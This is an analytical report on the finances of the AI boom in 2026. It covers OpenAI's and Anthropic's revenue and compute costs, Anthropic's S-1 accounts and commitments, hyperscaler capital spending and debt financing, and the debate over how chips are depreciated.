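OpenAI and Anthropic already have large sales, whereas many of the telecom carriers that went bankrupt had spent billions before they had many customers. You and Bye judge that both AI companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Their combined revenue run rate was $2.1bn at the start of 2024, $6.5bn a year later, $30bn at the start of 2026 and $105bn by August.

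Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0bn, an annual rate of $68bn. OpenAI took in $10bn in the same three months, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But OpenAI's run rate was about $50bn at the end of November, the same as two months before, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Using Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the two labs were earning about $118bn a year in the autumn.

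Exponential View estimates that generative AI revenue as a whole was approaching $200bn a year in August, so the two labs had a little over half of the market. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much as the two labs, according to Epoch AI. Much of the remaining revenue presumably goes to large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. If the labs' share has stayed the same, the market reached roughly $220bn a year by the autumn, about a third of the $630bn a year needed to cover the AI chips bought through 2026.

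### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus it had to file to sell shares to the public. A November amendment added third-quarter figures. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2bn, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
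|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | 132% | −$1.7bn | −13% |
| April–June | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn | 19% |
| July–September | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable donations. Anthropic's operating loss over the nine months was about $1.3bn, less than 4% of its revenue.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567m to two expenses, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It rented $5.0bn of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

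#### The $104bn loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was about $104bn, roughly three times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. For example, an investor might lend $10bn to a company worth $500bn, in return for a note that will convert into 2% of its shares. If the company's value doubles to $1tn, the 2% is worth $20bn. The accounts treat the note as a debt, so they record the $10bn increase as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

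The charge on the notes was large because Anthropic's value rose very quickly in 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a charge of $72.4bn for the first half, and *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports $21.9bn for the third quarter. Together these make up about 90% of the net loss for the nine months. Rubio-Licht attributes the third-quarter net loss of $23.3bn largely to computing costs, but the charge on the notes accounts for 94% of it.

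When the notes convert, the debt disappears and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller share of the company. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. The loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether Anthropic can pay for compute. The operating result and cash flow are better guides.

### Compute for customers and compute for research

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Its compute spending grew by nearly 80%, from about $5.5bn to $9.9bn, while its revenue grew 47%.

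Part of the increase came from paying more for each unit of compute. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, buying the same capacity under long contracts would have saved Anthropic about $1.7bn, and the compute share would have been about 49%. The 50% figure is a guess, because Anthropic describes the premium only as significant. The company plans to replace short-term capacity with its own cheaper dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

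A lab uses compute to answer customers' requests and to develop its next models. The cost of serving customers rises with use, but the cost of training a model is the same whether a thousand people or a billion use it. Epoch AI separates these two costs for three labs, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The table shows each as a share of revenue.

| Lab and period | Serving customers | Research | Total |
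|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 91% | 151% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 72% | 268% | 340% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 33% | 678% | 711% |

The smaller labs' totals are higher mainly because they spread the cost of research over much less revenue. MiniMax's revenue was $53m over nine months and Z.ai's was $27m over six, compared with Anthropic's $4.5bn for the year.

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, so its total compute spending fell from about 150% of revenue in 2025 to 58% in the third quarter of 2026. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4bn in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue. Anthropic's compute bill was about $5.5bn in the second quarter alone, so serving customers must have taken well under half of the half-year's compute spending.

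Kahn also gives $9.7bn as the first-half cost of compute and infrastructure for research, but that is too high to be compute alone. Adding it to the $2.4bn would put the first quarter's compute bill at about $6.6bn, more than Anthropic's total operating costs of about $6.4bn in that quarter. The $9.7bn probably includes researchers' pay.

Serving customers is very profitable at 15 cents of compute per dollar of sales. A lab that stopped all research would look like a rich software company, but probably not for long. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on its models, which customers liked less than OpenAI's new Astra. If customers leave when a competitor releases something better, labs need research compute to keep their revenue as well as to increase it.

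#### Why 58% is not comparable with the chip industry's 23%

Chip-makers' 23% covers only factories and machines, not the materials and power that go into each chip. Anthropic's 58%, however, includes the equivalent cost of serving each customer. It also includes the cloud companies' electricity, staff and profit, because Anthropic mostly rents its computing power.

Research compute is more comparable to chip-makers' research spending, which averages 14.6% of their sales. If serving customers again took 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, about 43% went to other compute, roughly three times the share that chip-makers spend on research. But the 43% includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, and much of it paid for hardware that a chip-maker would count as capital expenditure.

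Anthropic's accounting will also change as it moves away from renting compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres. Any servers it buys for them will count as capital expenditure.

Anthropic's 58% also depends on how it records sales. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and unlike OpenAI, it counts the cloud companies' cut of those sales as revenue. If that cut were 20%, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15.3bn by OpenAI's method, and compute spending would be 65% of that revenue. Its operating result would be the same, because Anthropic already counts the cut as a cost.

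### OpenAI's compute bill

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn, costs of $34bn and an operating loss of $20.9bn in 2025, according to accounts leaked to the press and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the $34bn went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. If nearly all of that was for compute, OpenAI spent almost 130% of its revenue on compute from Microsoft alone. Anthropic spent about 150% of its revenue on compute that year.

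They have since diverged. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Its revenue was a little under $7bn in the second quarter and $10bn in the third. At an annual run rate of $50bn, it would earn $12.5bn in the fourth quarter, and its first-quarter revenue was presumably no higher than its second. Revenue for the year would therefore be at most $36bn, and compute would cost at least 1.4 times that.

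OpenAI's third-quarter results fit this estimate. *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026) reports an operating loss of about $10.9bn, which means OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Part of the gap between the labs may come from ChatGPT's free users, who add to OpenAI's compute bill without paying. OpenAI depends on investors to cover the costs that its sales do not, while Anthropic could cover nearly all of its 2026 running costs from sales.

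### Whether the growth will last

Sales of a new technology often follow an S-shaped curve. They grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off once most of the likely customers have signed up. You and Bye suggest that the surges from ChatGPT and coding agents may be two such curves, one on top of the other, so the dispute is over how many more will follow.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, as would be expected if coding agents were the last big surge. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Demand for products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, may be close to saturation, or the third quarter may have been a pause in exponential growth. Anthropic predicts in its S-1 that its growth rate will decline over time.

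Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in revenue growth. They reduced the rise in revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600m. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

Competition explains more of the slowdown. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's growth had been slow before the third quarter, when revenue rose by nearly 50% with the help of new models and lower prices. Some of the business that Anthropic failed to win probably went to OpenAI. The two labs' combined revenue grew by about 47% in the quarter, which would multiply it by 4.7 over a year, the same pace as in 2025. On these figures, growth returned to its earlier trend after an unusually fast half-year.

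Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term compute are also evidence against saturated demand. A company whose customers had lost interest would have little reason to pay extra for immediate capacity, although Anthropic may have wanted some of it for research.

The best evidence for saturation is OpenAI's flat revenue run rate in October and November. But two months is a short time, and customers may have been moving back to Anthropic, in which case the two labs' combined revenue could still have been growing. If Anthropic's fourth quarter is also weak, customers switching between the two labs will no longer be a good explanation.

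#### Who the customers are

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo. By the usual definition, this means that customers Anthropic had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Total third-quarter revenue was about twelve times as high as a year before, so most of the increase probably came from those customers.

This supports the idea that better models create new demand, because the same companies found many more uses for Claude within a year. It also makes the revenue easier to lose. About 79% of it is pay-as-you-go, and a company that raised its spending ninefold in a year can cut it just as quickly if the extra use turns out not to be worth the money.

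Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7bn each on average, so losing one of average size would reduce its revenue by about 5%. It also has a broad base, with more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 over twelve months. Anthropic estimates that another 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Stricter enforcement would remove some of that income.

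Leading labs' revenue cannot keep growing at recent rates for long. You and Bye calculate that if it kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They also point out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted the existing ones. If combined revenue passes $300bn a year by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if progress stops then. Revenue would have to grow about 11% a month to reach $300bn by that date from the autumn's $118bn.

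### What Anthropic's commitments require

Anthropic's $895bn of commitments is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's compute plans, at about $750bn according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, are about 15 times its run rate. Neither total falls due at once. EconoTimes gives Anthropic's schedule:

- $69.8bn in the twelve months to September 2027
- about $447.5bn by the end of 2030, including, it appears, that first $69.8bn
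- nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, which averages about $30bn a year

Average payments after 2030 are less than the $40bn a year that Anthropic already spends on compute, so the years up to 2030 are the difficult ones. Between October 2027 and December 2030, the payments average about $116bn a year. Dividing each year's payments by the share of revenue spent on compute gives the revenue needed to support them. Anthropic roughly breaks even if it spends 58% of its revenue on compute, and a share of 40% would leave room for a healthy profit.

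| Period | Committed payments per year | Revenue needed at a 58% compute share | Revenue needed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70bn | $120bn | $175bn |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $116bn | $200bn | $290bn |

To earn $120bn in revenue over the next twelve months, Anthropic would have to grow about 24% a quarter, half its third-quarter rate. To earn $175bn, it would have to grow 42% a quarter, nearly its third-quarter rate. Averaging $200bn a year up to 2030 would require slower growth, about 50% a year from the third quarter of 2026, and averaging $290bn would require about 70% a year.

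The true requirement could be higher, because Anthropic expects another $150bn to $175bn of payments, not counted in the $895bn, under contracts that set no fixed amount. It could also be lower, because about $214bn of the $895bn is under contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If a quarter of the later payments were never made, the $200bn would drop to $150bn.

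Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8bn of contracted future sales at the end of June, which would cover less than two months of the first year's committed payments. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

If the pessimists are right and Anthropic's revenue stays at $68bn a year, the company would be short by about $20bn in the first year and $66bn each year after that. This assumes that its costs other than compute, excluding donations and pay in shares, stay at their third-quarter rate of about $18bn a year. Anthropic had $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which would last until about the autumn of 2029. The share sale it was preparing in November would raise roughly $60bn at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),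 enough to cover the shortfall for almost another year. Cutting research would save little, because some of the long-term contracts require payment even for unused capacity.

Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments with much slower growth than it has had, and could survive a long stall. Sustaining its compute growth is much harder. The first year's committed payments are only about 1.8 times its current yearly spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Another fourfold rise would take Anthropic's compute bill to about $160bn a year by the third quarter of 2027. If compute took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $270bn a year, more than the whole generative-AI market was earning in the autumn of 2026.

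## How the cloud companies pay for AI data centres

AI labs rent most of their compute, so another company has to buy the machines first. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210bn on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720bn to $740bn over the whole year.

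| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Share of revenue | Share of operating cash flow | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | 39% | 125% (over 12 months) | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | 40% | 121% | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | 49% | Below 100% | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | 54% | 106% | $135–145bn |

The capital expenditure figures for Amazon and Microsoft include some leased equipment that the companies will pay for later. Amazon's 125% comes from Amazon (2026), which reported operating cash flow of $168.3bn and free cash flow of minus $42.4bn over the past year.

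Together the four companies spent about 43% of their revenue on new assets. The chip industry has not gone above 34% in any year since 1980, and American telecom carriers reached roughly 40% at their peak in 2000. Amazon's share was as low as 39% only because most of its sales come from retail. Its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had capital expenditure of $51.1bn in the quarter, more than its revenue of $46.0bn.

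Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1tn. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, will rise from $957bn in 2026 to more than $1.5tn in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

### When spending overtook cash

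Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow and have money left for shareholders. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected when that would end by fitting growth curves to the quarterly accounts of the four companies and Oracle from early 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

At those rates, spending as a share of operating cash flow rises 1.38-fold a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). A company spending half its operating cash flow on new assets would be spending all of it in a little over two years. For the five companies combined, the spending and cash-flow curves cross around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI described this as an extrapolation, not a forecast. Starting the cash-flow curve earlier could move the crossing by a quarter either way, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter.

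The third-quarter results came close to that date. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62bn for the year to September, down from $151bn for the year to June. The later period includes the third quarter of 2026 instead of the third quarter of 2025, so free cash flow was $88bn lower in the 2026 quarter. The four companies averaged about $52bn a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was near that average, free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus $36bn.

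Epoch AI's forecasts were less accurate for individual companies. It expected free cash flow to turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's fell to minus $2.1bn in the third, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Only Microsoft's was still positive, and the company expects it to stay positive through its 2027 financial year, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026).

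Alphabet's $9.1bn shortfall was partly due to timing. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that changes in items such as unpaid bills, taxes and inventory absorbed $17.4bn of cash in the quarter. Some of that went into TPUs, Alphabet's own AI chips, which it now sells as complete systems. Without these changes, operating cash flow would have been about $60bn, enough to cover the $51.4bn of capital expenditure. But Alphabet's plan for the year implies spending $63bn to $73bn in the fourth quarter, which is more than $60bn would cover.

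The gap will probably widen. Analysts expected the five companies' yearly capital expenditure to rise by about $534bn between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by about $340bn, according to a Reuters analysis cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). That is $1.57 of extra spending for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

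The five cloud companies have come to rely more on debt to build data centres. Their debt grew by an amount equal to 9% of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). The borrowed money reaches data centres in several ways, and a different group bears the loss in each if AI revenue disappoints.

#### Bonds

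A bond is a loan that a company raises from many investors at once. Amazon sold $25bn of bonds in mid-2026, and investors offered to buy 2.5 times that amount. In March they had offered to buy 3.2 times the amount on sale, so demand had weakened a little. Alphabet sold $28.7bn of notes, a similar kind of debt, in the third quarter.

Amazon must repay its bonds out of all its businesses, including its shops, even if its new data centres stand empty. Its shareholders therefore take the first loss. Bondholders lose money only if Amazon as a whole cannot pay, although the market value of their bonds could fall long before that.

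#### New shares

Alphabet announced a share sale of $84.75bn in June 2026, the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. About $45bn was for general purposes such as AI data centres, including $10bn from Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet planned to sell the remaining $40bn gradually, mainly to cover taxes on the shares it gives its staff. The sale therefore provides much less than $84.75bn for data centres, although the gradual sales free cash that Alphabet would otherwise have spent on the taxes.

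Alphabet does not have to repay this money, so if the data centres earn too little, existing and new shareholders bear the loss. Meta may also raise money this way. It plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports, citing a filing, that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

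#### Leases and project companies

A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre that someone else builds. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41bn cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, leaving other investors to provide about $33bn. Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

While the leases run, Meta owes rent whether or not it needs the buildings, so a fall in demand would hurt Meta first. If a lease ends before the rent has paid off the building, the other owners and their lenders carry the remaining risk, unless Meta has guaranteed the building's value.

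Most of these promises appear neither in capital expenditure nor as debt on the balance sheet. FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers have about $820bn of lease-related commitments that they do not yet record as liabilities. Alphabet has $924bn of commitments to buy things like equipment and energy, and $152bn of other obligations, including leases that have not started. Some of these commitments run past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

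#### Loans secured on chips

The largest loan described in Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the machines if the rent stops. The lenders committed $34.5bn in three parts:

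| Part of the loan | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders are repaid last. If Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5bn, and the machines sold for $15bn, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $15bn. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would pay them the other $15bn they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the machines sold for $32bn, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2bn.

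Broadcom's maximum loss is reportedly $29bn. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would probably have to pay just as it lost a major customer.

#### Neoclouds

Anthropic gets the buildings for these TPUs through Fluidstack, a neocloud. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2bn to build data centres that Fluidstack will rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2bn at 7.75% interest.

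TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, so it pays for delays and overruns. Once a building is ready, the lenders depend on Fluidstack's rent, and Fluidstack depends on Anthropic's. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. The lenders lose money only if Google's support and the value of the buildings don't cover what they are owed. They charge two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which suggests that they see real risk in construction or in the limits on Google's promise.

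Google's shareholders therefore bear part of the risk of a building Google does not own. Google pays only if Fluidstack defaults, so the promise does not add to Google's capital expenditure.

#### Nvidia's investments in its customers

In November 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10bn in Anthropic, and Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5bn. Anthropic also committed to buy $30bn of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips, so some of Nvidia's money can come back to it as sales.

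If Anthropic failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a customer, as Lucent did when the carriers it had lent to went bankrupt. But Anthropic owes no interest on the money, so this investment can't push it into default the way a loan could. The investment is also small for Nvidia, at about 2% of a year's data-centre sales, though Nvidia has invested in other customers too, so its total exposure is larger.

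### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors reacted badly when third-quarter results showed how much cash the build-out was using. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it reported (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading that evening (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Microsoft, the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow, rose about 2.5% after its results. The companies also differed in other ways, as Alphabet's advertising business had grown more slowly than analysts expected and Amazon had given a weak sales forecast.

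The fall spread to the hyperscalers' suppliers. The main index of American chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Anthropic went public during this period. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering at $83 each that raised $93.5bn, the most in any stock-market listing. The next day they fell about 10% to $87.28, still 5% above the offering price, and Nvidia fell about 6%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

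The listing is good evidence that a leading lab could raise very large sums in a falling market. It raised $93.5bn, far more than the roughly $60bn that Anthropic's earlier price range implied. On the previous section's assumptions, including flat revenue of $68bn a year, Anthropic's cash would now last until about the end of 2030, when its heaviest committed payments end. The listing is weaker evidence about other companies, since Reuters reports that many AI and infrastructure firms have put off their own listings until 2027.

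The fall in share prices made little difference to a hyperscaler's cost of raising money. Alphabet lost about $500bn of market value on 29 October, implying a fall from about $4tn to $3.5tn. Selling $50bn of new shares would have meant giving up 1.3% of the company before the fall and 1.4% after it. Share prices would have to fall much further to stop Alphabet raising money, though its shareholders might object sooner.

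### How risky the borrowing is

Quartz concludes that the hyperscalers are very different borrowers from the telecom carriers. Telecom companies issued more than $500bn of bonds in the United States between 1996 and 2001. By 2002 the industry owed about $1tn, according to the head of the Federal Communications Commission at the time.

| | Telecom companies | Five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | About $1tn in 2002 | About $700bn in mid-2026 |
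| Debt compared with a year's revenue | Roughly three times | Roughly a third |
| New borrowing | More than $500bn of bonds in 1996–2001 | About $121bn in 2025, with $230–240bn forecast for 2026 |

The revenue comparison is loose because the carriers' figure is the American telephone industry's $300bn in revenue, and that industry may not match the companies that owed the debt. Even so, the hyperscalers owe several times less per dollar of revenue than the carriers did. When carriers failed, telecom bond investors recovered just over 20% of their money, and WorldCom's bondholders got 35.7 cents on the dollar.

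Lenders usually compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, which is its yearly earnings before interest, tax and the wear on its assets. FactSet finds that four of the five hyperscalers owe about one year of EBITDA or less, while financially sound American borrowers owe just under three years' worth on average. This measure makes companies that buy a lot of chips look better able to carry debt than they are, because it leaves out the cost of replacing the chips. Alphabet's depreciation, which EBITDA excludes, rose 49% in a year, to $8.4bn in the third quarter.

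#### The case that the money will last

The hyperscalers' older businesses are very profitable. Google's search, advertising and YouTube division made $39.2bn of operating profit in the third quarter, and Amazon as a whole made $28.1bn. If AI disappointed, these companies could stop building and repay their debts from businesses that do not depend on AI. Few of the new telecom carriers had comparable businesses.

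Demand for cloud computing is also growing faster than before. AWS's revenue rose 39% in a year and Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48%. Customers have signed contracts for work not yet delivered, worth $677bn at Microsoft (*FY27 Q1*) and $578bn at AWS (Amazon's earnings call). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts the company can fund its plan.

Epoch AI reports that lenders agreed to finance much of Anthropic's build-out before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. They provided $4.5bn of the chip loan without Broadcom's protection. Epoch AI expects lenders to become more comfortable as the first deals perform, which would make later deals larger and cheaper.

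The case study is strong evidence that lenders will finance one or two gigawatts on these terms. The lenders and Broadcom want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require up to about $690bn of loans for the computing systems alone, roughly as much as the five hyperscalers owe today. If Broadcom gave the same support each time, its share of the risk would approach $600bn. Lenders would have to accept much more risk without a guarantor or find other companies willing to act as guarantors.

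#### The case that the risk is hidden

Sceptics argue that the low debt figures leave out most of what the hyperscalers owe. Adding their $820bn of leases to their $700bn of debt brings the total to about $1.5tn, which is still less than one year's revenue. A hyperscaler with debt equal to one year's EBITDA would then owe a little over two years' worth, below the average of just under three. Future rent is also less of a burden than debt due today. But the $1.5tn excludes purchase commitments, and Alphabet's alone are $924bn.

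The cloud companies' order books depend heavily on a few AI labs. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625bn in signed orders. Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $44.9bn with Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a contract protects Microsoft if the customer changes its plans, but not if the customer runs out of money. OpenAI is still spending about twice what it earns, so for now Microsoft's largest set of orders depends on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

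Investments between suppliers and customers also make the cloud companies' profits look better than their cash flow. In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded $53.4bn of other income, mainly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. That was almost twice the $27.5bn of operating profit from its shops and cloud, but Amazon received no cash from the gain on the stake. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would report a loss on its investment just as Anthropic, one of its large cloud customers, found it harder to raise money.

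These objections apply much more to some companies than to others. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and its capital expenditure reached 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier. It has also signed 15- to 19-year leases worth almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the 2027 financial year. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, the label for bonds with a substantial risk of default. According to Quartz, Oracle would need 7.4 years of operating profit to repay its debt, and it looks more like the old telecom carriers than like the other hyperscalers.

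Neoclouds are weaker still, because they have no older business to fall back on. Many have borrowed against chips whose resale value is uncertain, and they rely on a few customers for their revenue. If AI revenue falls short, their lenders are likely to lose money well before Amazon's or Alphabet's do.

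## How long AI chips earn money, and whether cheaper computing raises total spending

A company that builds too much can still recover some of its money if the capacity lasts until customers want it. But AI chips lose value quickly even when idle, because computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year. After four years, a new chip costing $35 does the work of one that cost $100, so a chip left idle for that time would have lost about two-thirds of its value without earning anything.

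### What an AI data centre leaves behind

Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, according to company remarks quoted by Fitzgerald. The other 35% went into data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If everything Alphabet bought that quarter, about $51bn, sat unused for six years, the $33bn of servers and networking equipment would be worth nothing in its accounts. The $18bn of data centres, assuming an average life of 25 years, would still be worth about $14bn, just over a quarter of the $51bn.

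| Asset | Period over which owners spread the cost | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers and networking | 5 to 6 years | Newer chips that do more per dollar and per watt |
| Data-centre buildings and their equipment | 7 to 40 years | Racks that need more power and cooling than the building can supply |
| Grid connection | No fixed term | Very little, while the site is in use |
| Telecom fibre and conduits | Decades | Better fibre, which can often go into the old conduits |
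| Railways and steel mills | 40 to 45 years | Loss of traffic or customers |

The last row comes from Brightman, a critic of comparisons between AI and the railways, whose article Fortune (2026) describes. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) similarly argues that creditors of bankrupt AI companies would recover the most from sites with working grid connections, while the chips would sell as outdated inventory. That seems right for a long slump, but a buyer of the site would still need new chips, which are the larger part of the cost.

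### The dispute over depreciation

Cloud companies choose how many years to spread the cost of a server over, and a longer period raises their profits today. A $60,000 server with a stated life of five years reduces profit by $12,000 a year. After three years, $24,000 of the cost remains. If the owner then extends the stated life to six years, it spreads the $24,000 over three years instead of two, and the yearly charge falls to $8,000. The total charge and the cash paid are the same either way.

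Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American housing crash, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their earnings by extending the assumed lives of their chips (Li, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*). He argued that these lives should not be getting longer when Nvidia brings out new chips every two to three years. He estimated that the practice would understate the companies' costs by $176bn between 2026 and 2028. 张 notes that Burry's fund had bet against Nvidia.

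If Burry is right about the hardware, his total is probably too low. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $730bn in 2026. If 65% of that went on servers and networking, as at Alphabet, the yearly charge on these purchases would be $79bn over six years and $158bn over three. One year's purchases would therefore understate costs by up to $79bn a year. (That is somewhat too high, because Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses.)

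The companies have not all changed their servers' useful lives in the same direction. Microsoft extended its servers' lives from four years to six in 2022, according to The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*. The table shows later changes at Amazon and Meta, using figures from The Stack and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

| Company | Start of change | Stated life of servers | Effect |
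|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022, in two steps | 4 years to 5 | |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 years to 6 | Depreciation $3.2bn lower in 2024 |
| Meta | January 2025 | 5 years to 5.5 | Depreciation about $2.9bn lower in 2025 |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 years to 5, for some equipment | Net income $1.0bn lower in 2025 |

Usvyatsky (2025), in *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*, connects Amazon's reversal on server lifespans to the faster pace of change brought by AI. Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early. It expected the reversal to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7bn, but it changed the accounting for its heavy equipment at the same time and expected that to add $0.9bn, according to Calcbench's *More on Depreciation Adjustments* (2025).

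#### The companies' replies

Before the AI boom, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said the company had made an earlier extension to its servers' useful lives because better software put less stress on the machines, Data Center Frontier's *Sturdier Servers* reported. He was talking about ordinary servers. AI chips run much hotter, and Carpinelli and colleagues mention that heat may make them fail more often.

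A second reply is that old chips that can no longer train the largest models move to easier work, such as answering customers' requests. theCUBE Research expects this reuse to keep AI hardware earning money, but also expects Nvidia's faster releases to shorten the hardware's stated life from six years to five. Carpinelli and colleagues agree that reuse weakens the accounting complaint. They are more worried about cash, since a company that must replace its machines every few years has less left for shareholders, even if revenue is growing quickly.

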